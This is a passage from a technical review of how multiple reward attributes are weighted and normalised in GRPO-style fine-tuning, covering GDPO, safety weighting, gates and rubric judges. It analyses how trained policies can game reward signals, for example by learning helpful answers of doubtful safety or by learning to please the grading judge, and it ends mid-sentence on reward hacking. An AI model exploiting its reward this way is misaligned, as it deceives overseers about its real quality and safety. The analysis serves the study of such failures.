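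The gain may come from the finer criteria under the permanent dimensions, since they also adapt to the prompt and the pictures. Or UnifiedReward-Flex may simply be a better judge than its predecessor. It was trained on 90,000 evaluations by GPT-5.2 and then on human preferences, and it picks the preferred picture more often (69.2 against 66.0 percent on the benchmark MMRB2). The training prompts came from an extended version of UniGenBench, which gives all the trained models the same advantage on that benchmark.

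Results for video were similar. Training the video model Wan2.1 with UnifiedReward-Flex raised its score for the amount of motion from 58.6 to 70.8. The fixed checklist left it at 58.3, and VideoReward, a conventional reward model, lowered it to 41.6. Adapting the reward to prompts that call for action may have prevented the drift toward static videos that Xu and colleagues saw with DPO. UnifiedReward-Flex slowed training only modestly, with each step for FLUX.1-dev taking 143 seconds, compared with 124 for UnifiedReward-Think.

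Comparing pictures in pairs partly protects against the problem with the shop sign, because the same criteria and weights apply to both pictures. But each picture takes part in eight comparisons and can affect the criteria in all of them. A portrait with an attractive sign might add lettering to the criteria in all eight and win more often as a result. The gains on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts were not used in training, suggest that this was not a serious problem here. Training a second policy with criteria written from the prompt alone would test this directly.

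### Weighing safety against helpfulness

Safety should count for more than helpfulness when a request is dangerous, and hardly count when the question is about geometry. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, PragmaSafe, to train a reward model to make this distinction for questions about images. GPT-4o rated six answers to each question from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It then chose one of five pairs of weights for the two scores, from (1, 0) for a harmless query to (0, 1) for an explicitly dangerous one.

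GPT-4o is instructed to consider the set of answers as well as the query when choosing the weights, and to use (0.5, 0.5) when a borderline query has produced a real dilemma, such as a choice between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but useless one. The weights then depend on the outputs but are the same for all six, much as in the whole-group solution described above.

A later step makes the weights differ between answers. GPT-4o gives every rating five times, and Wen and colleagues shift the weights toward the dimension on which its ratings agree more. Suppose the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.7, 0.3) and the harmlessness ratings vary more. The weights then move a random fraction of the way toward (1, 0). If that fraction is one half, they become (0.85, 0.15), and an answer rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness scores 1.55 instead of 1.1.

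The purpose is to rely on the more dependable ratings and to keep the reward model from settling on a few fixed weightings. A troubling side effect is that safety gets less weight for answers where GPT-4o's safety ratings are uncertain. This happens with three of the five initial weightings, while the other two, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), don't change. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward by learning to write helpful answers of doubtful safety.

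One head of the finished reward model predicts helpfulness, another harmlessness and a third the weighted score. GRPO uses only the third. Since this head takes both the prompt and the answer as input, the relative weight it gives to helpfulness and harmlessness can vary between answers in the same group. The model does not output these weights, so a developer cannot look them up.

Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise risky images, then applied GRPO. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate against the original model on the SPA-VL benchmark from 70 to 87 percent for helpfulness and from 65 to 88 percent for harmlessness. The gains on BeaverTails-V were smaller, from 59 to 63 percent for helpfulness and from 66 to 68 percent for harmlessness. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce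 the responses GPT-4o favours.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing whether the prompt should influence the weighting. In an alternative reward model, a small network computes the final score from only the predicted helpfulness and harmlessness, so it combines them by the same rule for every prompt. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two points, this model agreed with the weighted labels 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent for the main version. The policy trained on it barely improved on the original model, with win rates on BeaverTails-V of 51 percent for helpfulness and 53 percent for harmlessness. The policy trained on the main version reached 63 and 68 percent.

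We would expect this if the prompt matters, but the two reward models differed in other ways too. The alternative learned in two stages, with most of the network frozen in the second, while the main version learned everything together. A third version, with a single head that could read both the prompt and the answer, did worst, at 79.1 percent, so access to the prompt was evidently not enough by itself. A cleaner experiment would keep the helpfulness and harmlessness heads unchanged and train one policy with fixed weights and another with weights computed from the prompt.

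## Turning several scores into one update

GRPO needs a single advantage for each output. When an output has several attribute scores, a trainer can add them up and normalise the total, or normalise each attribute's scores within the group and then add them up. The two methods can rank the same outputs differently.

### Summing first or normalising first

Most implementations sum the attribute scores before computing advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose a prompt has two outputs, each scored 0 or 1 on two attributes. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. An output that beats the other on both attributes therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single attribute.

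Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises first. For output i and attribute k,

Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − r̄ₖ) / sₖ

where r̄ₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of attribute k's scores within the group. The trainer then adds up the attributes with their weights,

Sᵢ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵢₖ

and normalises the result over the whole batch, meaning all outputs for all prompts in the training step:

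Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − S̄_batch) / (s_batch + ε)

In the example, S is now 0.71 for a win on one attribute and 1.41 for a win on both. The last step divides every group by the same number, so the ratio between these two values stays the same. This step is meant to stop the advantages from growing as a developer adds attributes.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives Sᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ/sₖ)(rᵢₖ − r̄ₖ). GDPO is still a weighted sum, but it divides each weight by the attribute's spread within the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the same point and argues that conflicting attributes can still interfere with each other. The effective weights wₖ/sₖ depend on the group's outputs but are the same for every output in the group.

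Suppose that, of four outputs, the first passes only attribute 1, the second and third pass only attribute 2, and the fourth passes neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5, and the fourth −1.5. GDPO's sums are 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37. The first output has the highest sum because fewer outputs passed attribute 1, which gives that attribute a smaller standard deviation. This helps if the policy most needs to learn from rare successes. GDPO also magnifies rare failures in the same way.

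Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces far more, and the gap grows with the size of the group and the number of attributes. But a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the advantages are more accurate, since adding random numbers to the scores would also raise it. They also mistakenly say GDPO gives nonzero advantages to three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one attribute and (0, 0, 1) on another. With equal weights, the first attribute contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes the opposite, so the sums are all zero, as they are with GRPO.

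A stronger argument for GDPO is that summing scores before normalising them gives more influence to attributes whose scores vary more. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that normalising the total down-weights the less variable score by the ratio of the two standard deviations. If two attributes have equal weights but standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.3, the first has four times the influence. GDPO removes this imbalance, so the developer's weights apply to scores with the same spread.

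### How GDPO performs in training

The best evidence on training stability in *GDPO* comes from tool calling, in which a model writes requests to external programs in a fixed format. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four outputs per prompt. One reward scored the format as 0 or 1, and the other scored the correctness of the requests from −3 to 3. The table gives results on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs per method.

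| Training method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 | not given | not given |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The training curves show the median and interquartile range of the five runs. GDPO finished higher than GRPO on both rewards, but the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more from run to run.

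The version without the division never learned the format, possibly because the reward differences due to format were too small. When all four outputs for a prompt were equally correct, only the format distinguished them. GRPO's division scaled that difference up, while without it the difference stayed small compared with correctness gaps of up to six points elsewhere in the batch.

The team trained three models on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, GRPO lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, from 29.8 to 23.1 percent, but GDPO lowered it only to 29.4 percent. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 91.5 to 10.8 percent with GRPO and to 6.5 percent with GDPO.

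GDPO left fewer answers over the limit than GRPO for all three models on all five benchmarks. The smallest model was also more accurate with GDPO on every benchmark, but in the ten comparisons on the two larger models, GDPO had higher accuracy in five and GRPO in four, with one tie.

The paper's evidence of collapse also comes from the smallest model. After about 400 steps of GRPO, its correctness reward began to fall and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness continued to improve and the longest answers continued to shorten. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages. They do not say how many runs these results represent, so the decline may not be typical of GRPO.

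For programming, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing tests and for keeping fully correct solutions short. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer buggy programs and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

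They also tried GDPO without the final normalisation over the batch and report that some runs failed to converge, though they do not say how many. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives that, with a single attribute, this normalisation makes GDPO's advantages equal to GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose scores are not all tied. If 44 percent of groups are tied, as in the Big-Math estimate for groups of eight, the factor is 1.34. The normalisation therefore keeps the typical advantage the same size even as more groups become tied.

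Other teams have had mixed success with GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code. Over four benchmarks, GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points higher for one with 7 billion. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train the image model FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and a score for faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either score alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both and improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

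### When a trivial difference cancels a real one

Most of the scores in the original GDPO experiments were 0 or 1. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of such a score is between 0.35 and 0.53 unless all eight values are the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation can therefore change the relative size of advantages by a factor of at most 1.51. Finer-grained scores have no such limit, so dividing by a tiny standard deviation can give a trivial difference on one attribute as much influence as a real difference on another.

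In an example not taken from these papers, one output fails attribute 1 and the other passes it, so they score 0 and 1. On attribute 2 they score 0.501 and 0.500. Normalising each attribute separately gives (−0.71, 0.71) for attribute 1 and (0.71, −0.71) for attribute 2. Each output's values sum to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between success and failure. Normalising the sums over the batch can't restore that difference, because they are equal. Summing the raw scores first gives totals of 0.501 and 1.500, which normalise to advantages of −0.71 and 0.71.

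In a larger group, trivial differences can reverse the ranking. Suppose four outputs score 0, 0, 1 and 1 on attribute 1, and 0.502, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 on attribute 2. GDPO's sums are 0.30, −0.48, 0.48 and −0.30. If the batch average is close to zero, training encourages the first output, which failed on attribute 1, and discourages the fourth, which succeeded. Expected scores make this problem more likely because they turn exact ties into tiny differences.

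Summing first has a similar weakness when attributes conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that opposed attributes can cancel in the total, which shrinks the shared standard deviation and amplifies noise. If one output scores 0.90 and 0.30 on two attributes and another scores 0.30 and 0.91, the totals are 1.20 and 1.21, and GRPO turns this gap of 0.01 into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO gives both outputs an advantage of zero, which is probably better if the gap is noise. But GDPO uses a separate standard deviation for each attribute, so with five attributes, any of five standard deviations could be too small.

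GDPO can still work with fine-grained scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained image-captioning models using continuous scores for precision, coverage and language, and reported better results with GDPO than with GRPO. Such scores are probably safe if the outputs in most groups differ clearly on every attribute.

One fix is to divide each attribute by its standard deviation over the whole batch. If attribute 2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch, a lead of 0.001 adds 0.01 to the difference between two outputs instead of 1.41. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tested this scaling on language models that recommend products or other items. The reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could give an item named by one of 40 people the same advantage as an item named by all 40.

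In one run without a length control, divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* treats this as a worst case because another model trained normally with a length control. Scaling over the batch allowed steady improvement, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better results with a 2-billion-parameter model. A developer could also set a minimum for each attribute's divisor, based on how much the judge's scores vary when it rescores the same output.

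Hu and colleagues keep the summed reward and change only the divisor:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / ( √[ Σⱼ Σₖ ρⱼₖ ] + ε )

Here R is the weighted total and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between attributes j and k within the group. When there is only one attribute, its correlation with itself is 1, so the method barely rescales the scores, much like Dr. GRPO. In the example with four outputs, it gives both failures about −1.09 and both successes about 1.09. In the example with two outputs, however, the correlation between the attributes is −1, so the correlations sum to zero. The divisor shrinks to ε, which makes the advantages very large.

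On the coding tasks, this method had the highest average pass rate at every model size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. These comparisons use one reported figure per method and model.

GDPO also partly double-counts correlated attributes. The covariance between the sum S and attribute k's normalised score is wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ, summed over the other attributes j. If three attributes each have weight 1, two of them have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the covariances are 1.9, 1.9 and 1. HelpSteer2's ratings of correctness and helpfulness are even more strongly correlated, so a reward that includes both would largely count the same quality twice.

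*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes whitening, a transformation that makes the normalised attributes uncorrelated before the trainer adds them. This prevents double counting, but it can magnify noise. For two attributes with a correlation of 0.9, standard whitening multiplies what they share by 0.73 and the small differences between them by 3.2.

### The reward decomposition theorem

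Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, try to settle by proof how much the order of operations matters. Their joint objective applies GRPO to the weighted sum of the attributes. Their decomposed objective is a weighted sum of separate GRPO objectives, one for each attribute, which resembles GDPO without the normalisation over the batch. The Reward Decomposition Theorem limits how much lower the best policy for the decomposed objective can score on the joint objective than the best policy for the joint objective itself:

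loss ≤ [K(K − 1)/(2G)] · Σ wⱼwₖ |Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)| + [(K − 1)/G] · σ²

K is the number of attributes, G is the group size, and the sum runs over all pairs of attributes. For each attribute, Adams and colleagues take the variance of the difference between the advantage from that attribute alone and the advantage from the total. The largest of these variances is σ².

The theorem assumes that the objective changes smoothly with the model's parameters and that every score lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes a limit on nested tool calls, because the paper is about agents. The last assumption is that the variance of the gradient noise stays below a limit that grows with the number of attributes and shrinks as groups get larger.

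The loss can never be negative, because no policy scores higher on the joint objective than the best joint policy. The theorem therefore can't show that decomposition improves training. It can only put an upper bound on the harm, and only if the joint objective is what the developer wants.

Adams and colleagues conclude that separate optimisation loses little when attributes rise and fall together. Their formula does not support this, because it uses the absolute value of the covariance. A covariance of 0.3 gives the same limit as one of −0.3, and the limit is lowest when the attributes are unrelated. The formula also implies that the loss disappears in very large groups. This is hard to explain, since dividing by separate standard deviations changes the attributes' relative weights however large the group is.

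They also ran simulations, in which the decomposed policy reached 83 percent of the joint policy's score when their measure of alignment was −0.5, 94 percent when it was 0 and 99.8 percent when it was 0.9. They define alignment as the sum of the weighted covariances divided by the variance of the total reward. But that variance includes every covariance twice, plus the attributes' own variances, so alignment must stay below 0.5. With two attributes it can't exceed 0.25, yet the paper reports 0.71 for a training run with two. The simulations are weak evidence for the theorem because 0.9 and 0.71 are impossible under the paper's own definition.

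### Why a larger weight may not set a priority

Weights set how much each attribute counts relative to the others. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity has a weight of 0.5, correctness adds twice as much reward as brevity. What the policy learns first also depends on how easily it can change each attribute. A model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens much faster than it can learn competition mathematics. In the mathematics runs in *GDPO*, models trained with GRPO and with GDPO both reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

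Liu and colleagues then tried to favour correctness by reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 points with either method at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

GRPO's normalisation is part of the reason. When all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, only the length reward separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length reward's weight. GDPO applies the weight after normalising each attribute, so it still has an effect. Even with GDPO, though, these groups push the policy only toward shorter answers.

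*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which a small extra reward was added to each step of an agent's task. Training collapsed at every coefficient tried across a tenfold range, and the advantages stayed about equally large. The paper's explanation is that normalisation cancels the coefficient whenever the extra reward accounts for most of the differences within a group.

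Changing the weights can also backfire. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. They rewarded correct syntax, readability and fidelity to the description, and compared 48 configurations. Equal weights consistently did better than weights that emphasised one of the three. Extra weight on an attribute did not improve it and sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow set of poor diagrams. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, so the exact results may not carry over to GRPO.

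### Conditional rewards

Instead of lowering the weight of an easy attribute, a developer can make it count only after the output succeeds on a harder one:

r′_easy = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

With an ordinary length reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1 point. If the length reward also requires a correct answer, the short wrong answer earns 0 and the long correct one still earns 1. A short correct answer earns 2 either way. With this requirement, no answer earns the length reward when the whole group is wrong, so the policy can't improve its score on unsolved problems just by writing less.

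The table gives results on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Length reward | Training method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Conditional | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Conditional | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

GDPO with the conditional reward was more accurate than the original model on all five mathematics benchmarks and produced far fewer overlong answers. It was the only combination in the table to improve on the original model's AIME accuracy. Changing the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect once that reward was conditional, as lowering the weight steadily increased the number of overlong answers.

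The drawback of this rule is a weaker limit on length, particularly for problems the policy can't solve. The rule also makes the harder score more important. In these experiments, that score came from code that compared each answer with the known solution. If a judge supplied it instead and wrongly failed an answer, the answer would lose the reward for both attributes.

### Weights that change during training

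Another approach shifts weight toward attributes that still have room to improve. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a judge that compares every pair of outputs in a group and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion in a rubric.

They first compute each output's reward with the original weights. An output earns 2 points for a clear win over another output, 1 for a narrow win and 0 for a tie, and loses the same amounts for defeats. A softmax then turns these rewards into shares pᵢ, with larger shares for better outputs. The saturation of criterion k is

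Pₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ · s̄ᵢₖ / 10

where s̄ᵢₖ is output i's average score on that criterion. The new weight is proportional to

wₖ · (1 − Pₖ + ε)^γ, with γ = 2

Suppose two criteria have equal weights and saturations of 0.9 and 0.5. The factors are about 0.01 and 0.25, so the first criterion's share of the total weight falls from half to 4 percent. The trainer then applies the new weights to every output in the group, recomputing the rewards from the same scores without calling the judge again.

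Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks of writing, conversation, science and health. This table gives the averages. The weighted-sum and Focal Reward rows show the better of two versions, one starting from equal weights and the other from weights that GPT-4o chose.

| How the trainer combined the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
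| Veto if an output breaks a strict rule | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward improved the averages by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The paper's claim that Focal Reward won all 18 comparisons depends on picking the better of its two versions each time. On Arena-Hard, for example, the version of Qwen3-8B that started from equal weights scored 59.8, while the best fixed weights scored 60.2.

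Huang and colleagues also prove that the best weights grow with the room left for improvement, but they assume that a criterion with more room carries more useful signal, which is not always true. If no answer can satisfy a criterion, or the judge misunderstands it, all the scores will be low and the remaining differences will be mostly noise. Focal Reward would then give that noise more weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* applies the same weighting idea to GDPO's normalised attributes, and its method reduces to GDPO when γ is 0.

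In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two other ways to adjust weights. One gives extra reward when the policy reaches a better combination of objectives than before, and the other calculates new weights from the objectives' gradients. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, they report better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights.

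Fixed weights can't reach every good compromise. Suppose the policy can achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on two attributes. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced option always scores 0.4 and one of the extremes scores at least 0.5, so the balanced option never has the highest score.

### When one attribute pays for another

In a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can compensate for failure on another. GDPO allows this too, because it adds up the normalised scores. A developer may want this, for example when a slightly dull picture has excellent lettering, but it can be dangerous when one of the attributes is safety.

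Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller they can take after drinking. Answer A is detailed but recommends a dangerous dose, B is cautious and incomplete, and C refuses to help. Their helpfulness scores h are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and their safety scores s are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | A: dangerous | B: cautious | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.6h + 0.4s | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
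| Minimum of h and s | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Saturating transform: 0.6 ln h + 0.4 ln s | −0.64 | −0.51 | −1.38 |
| Constraint: h + λ(s − 0.7), with λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gate: weighted sum if s ≥ 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Only the weighted sum ranks the dangerous answer first. Raising the weight of safety to 0.5 would correct this, but at weights above 0.67 the refusal would rank first. The range of suitable weights differs from prompt to prompt.

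Using the minimum score as the reward rules out compensation, but it rewards an output only for improving its worst attribute. It also relies on a single noisy score, whereas averaging several would reduce the noise. In the *Focal Reward* experiments, emphasising the lowest score gave a worse average benchmark result than a weighted sum for all three models. Those benchmarks mostly measure general quality, for which some compensation is reasonable, so they provide little evidence about how the minimum would affect safety.

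Saturating transforms are a compromise. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a Bradley–Terry score r with

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. Raising r from two points below the reference to the reference itself adds 1.43 to u. Raising it another two points adds only 0.57, and the next two add 0.11. The policy therefore gains more by repairing a weak attribute than by improving a strong one. The sum of the transformed scores behaves roughly like a logical "and", since it is high only when every attribute is good enough.

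*PaCo-RL* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder transform to train models that produce consistent sets of images. It replaces a score R with ln(1 + R) if the score varies a lot relative to its mean, so that it can't dominate the total. Raising R from 0 to 0.5 then increases the transformed score by 0.41, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 0.29. A high score on one attribute can still largely make up for a low score on another. That is acceptable for image consistency, but the transform would be too weak for safety.

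With a constraint, the developer sets a target for the average safety of the answers. The trainer raises λ when average safety is below the target and lowers it when average safety is above. In the example, A wins when λ is below 0.83, B wins between 0.83 and 2, and C wins above 2, so the policy could learn to refuse if λ overshoots. A constraint on the average also allows a few very dangerous answers if the rest are safe enough.

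In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constraints to set upper limits instead. They observed that raising an attribute's score beyond a certain point can make the outputs worse. Their method adjusts the weights during training to keep each score within its limit. The developer has to find these limits with a separate measure of quality.

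A gate or veto is the strictest rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train an agent that talks with simulated dementia patients. A judge checks each conversation for serious safety violations, such as approving a dangerous action. An unsafe conversation gets an advantage of −λ in place of the one computed from its other rewards. Because the veto is applied after normalisation, it still discourages unsafe conversations when the whole group is unsafe. A gate inside the reward would give them all the same score and therefore an advantage of zero.

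They claim that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one. This holds only if λ is large enough, because the other rewards can give a safe conversation an advantage as low as −5.

Song and colleagues also replace GDPO's normalised scores with ranks, since a single outlier can push many tied outputs below zero. If seven of eight outputs score 0 and one scores 1, normalisation gives the seven −0.35 each, while ranks between −1 and 1 give them −0.14 each. But ranks don't solve the cancellation problem, because a lead of 0.001 still counts as a full rank. Finally, they reward each turn of a conversation for reducing the patient's distress and resistance.

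They compared several combinations on 200 scenarios that they had kept out of training, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge.

| Training method | Quality of care | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| GDPO with ranks, turn rewards and veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto removed more than 60 percent of the violations in both comparisons. It lowered the quality of care slightly when Song and colleagues added it to GDPO alone, but not when they combined it with the other changes.

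## Experiments that compare single and decomposed rewards

A direct test of decomposition would train one policy on a single score and another on attribute scores, and keep everything else the same. Most of the experiments described so far are not direct tests. *GDPO* compares two ways of combining the same attributes, with five runs per method. *Pref-GRPO* improved an image model using only overall comparisons. VisionReward differs from the single-score reward models in its training data, underlying model and checklist.

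Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison for text in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant, false and missing information in long answers, and rewarded individual segments as well as whole answers. This worked better than training on one overall preference score, but their method changed both the number of scores and the amount of text each score covers.

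### Giving the judge a list of criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent comparison for text. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model wrote a rubric based on a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending the smaller dose and explaining why it is smaller. Each criterion has a label, such as essential, important or optional.

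Gunjal and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in several ways. In the baseline, it rated each answer from 1 to 10 without further guidance. In one rubric method, it checked every criterion separately, and the trainer calculated the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1 and important ones 0.7, so an answer that met two essential criteria but missed an important one scored 2/2.7, or 0.74. In the other rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

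In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 28 percent over the baseline on HealthBench-1k. HealthBench-1k contains 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which a judge scores answers against physicians' criteria. In the revised version of the paper, they report a gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

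In both versions, these figures are for the best rubric method. In the revised version, the judge in that method reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating, so the trainer receives no scores for individual criteria. The headline gain is therefore evidence that it helps to tell a judge what to look for, but not that it helps to add up attribute scores. Gunjal and colleagues consider the weighted sum easier to interpret but say that fixed weights can be brittle.

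Another set of runs used HealthBench prompts outside HealthBench-1k for training and HealthBench-1k for testing. These runs separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. In every run, the judge gave each response one overall rating.

| What guided the judge | HealthBench-1k score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
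| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1. A rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12.0. This is less than the sum of the two gains, so the rubric and the reference probably supply some of the same information. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating against a reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

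The gain from rubrics does not seem to depend on a stronger model writing them. In similar runs without reference answers, the score was 32.7 with rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the judge, and 31.9 with rubrics written by the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct. Extra judge calls can't explain the gain either, because a judge that reads the whole rubric needs one call per answer, as in the baseline. A rubric written in advance may help by making the judge apply the same criteria to all 16 answers in a group. Without it, the judge might give more weight to completeness in one call and to caution in the next. Scoring a fixed set of answers repeatedly, with and without rubrics, would test this, but Gunjal and colleagues did not measure how repeatable the scores were.

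The range of criteria seems to matter more than their weights. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. But the run that scored 37.2 seems to have the same setup as the one that scored 35.9 in the table, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics make results vary less between judges of different sizes. They trained policies with four judges, and rubrics improved the result for each one, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The standard deviation across judges was 1.2 points with rubrics and 1.6 without. Most of that difference comes from one weak judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, whose policy scored 22.0 without rubrics and 26.7 with them. Consistency between judges is useful, but it is a different property from score repeatability or training stability.

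In a separate test, rubrics helped judge models of every size pick clinicians' answers over deliberately worsened copies. This test may favour rubrics, because the best rubrics were based on reference answers, which were probably the same clinicians' answers that the judges were supposed to pick.

The evaluation has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini judged the policies during training and also scored the finished policies on HealthBench, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with this judge. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues average ten runs on GPQA-Diamond, but these are repeated tests of each trained model, so they do not measure training stability.

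Explicit criteria also help judges of pictures. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model write criteria from a small set of labelled examples. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it reaches the correct label, and revise it otherwise. The table shows how often three judges agreed with people, as a simple average over four benchmarks for generated and edited pictures.

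| Judge | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.6 | 74.9 |

Every judge improved on every benchmark with rubrics. GPT-5 with rubrics did about as well as Gemini without them. The choice of judge made a bigger difference, since Gemini without rubrics beat Qwen with them by 8.7 points. Researchers who introduce a rubric and a better judge together could therefore easily attribute the gain from the better judge to the rubric. The rubrics also contain information from the labelled examples, which the judges without rubrics presumably did not have.

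Tian and colleagues then trained FLUX.1-dev on the rubric-guided verdicts. Its GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with Qwen as the judge and to 0.80 with Gemini. The results on their project page compare the trained models with the original FLUX.1-dev and other image models, so they show that training on rubric-guided verdicts works, but not whether it works better than training on the same judges' verdicts without rubrics.

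### Resistance to reward hacking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied which scoring errors do the most damage in training. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the training objective is

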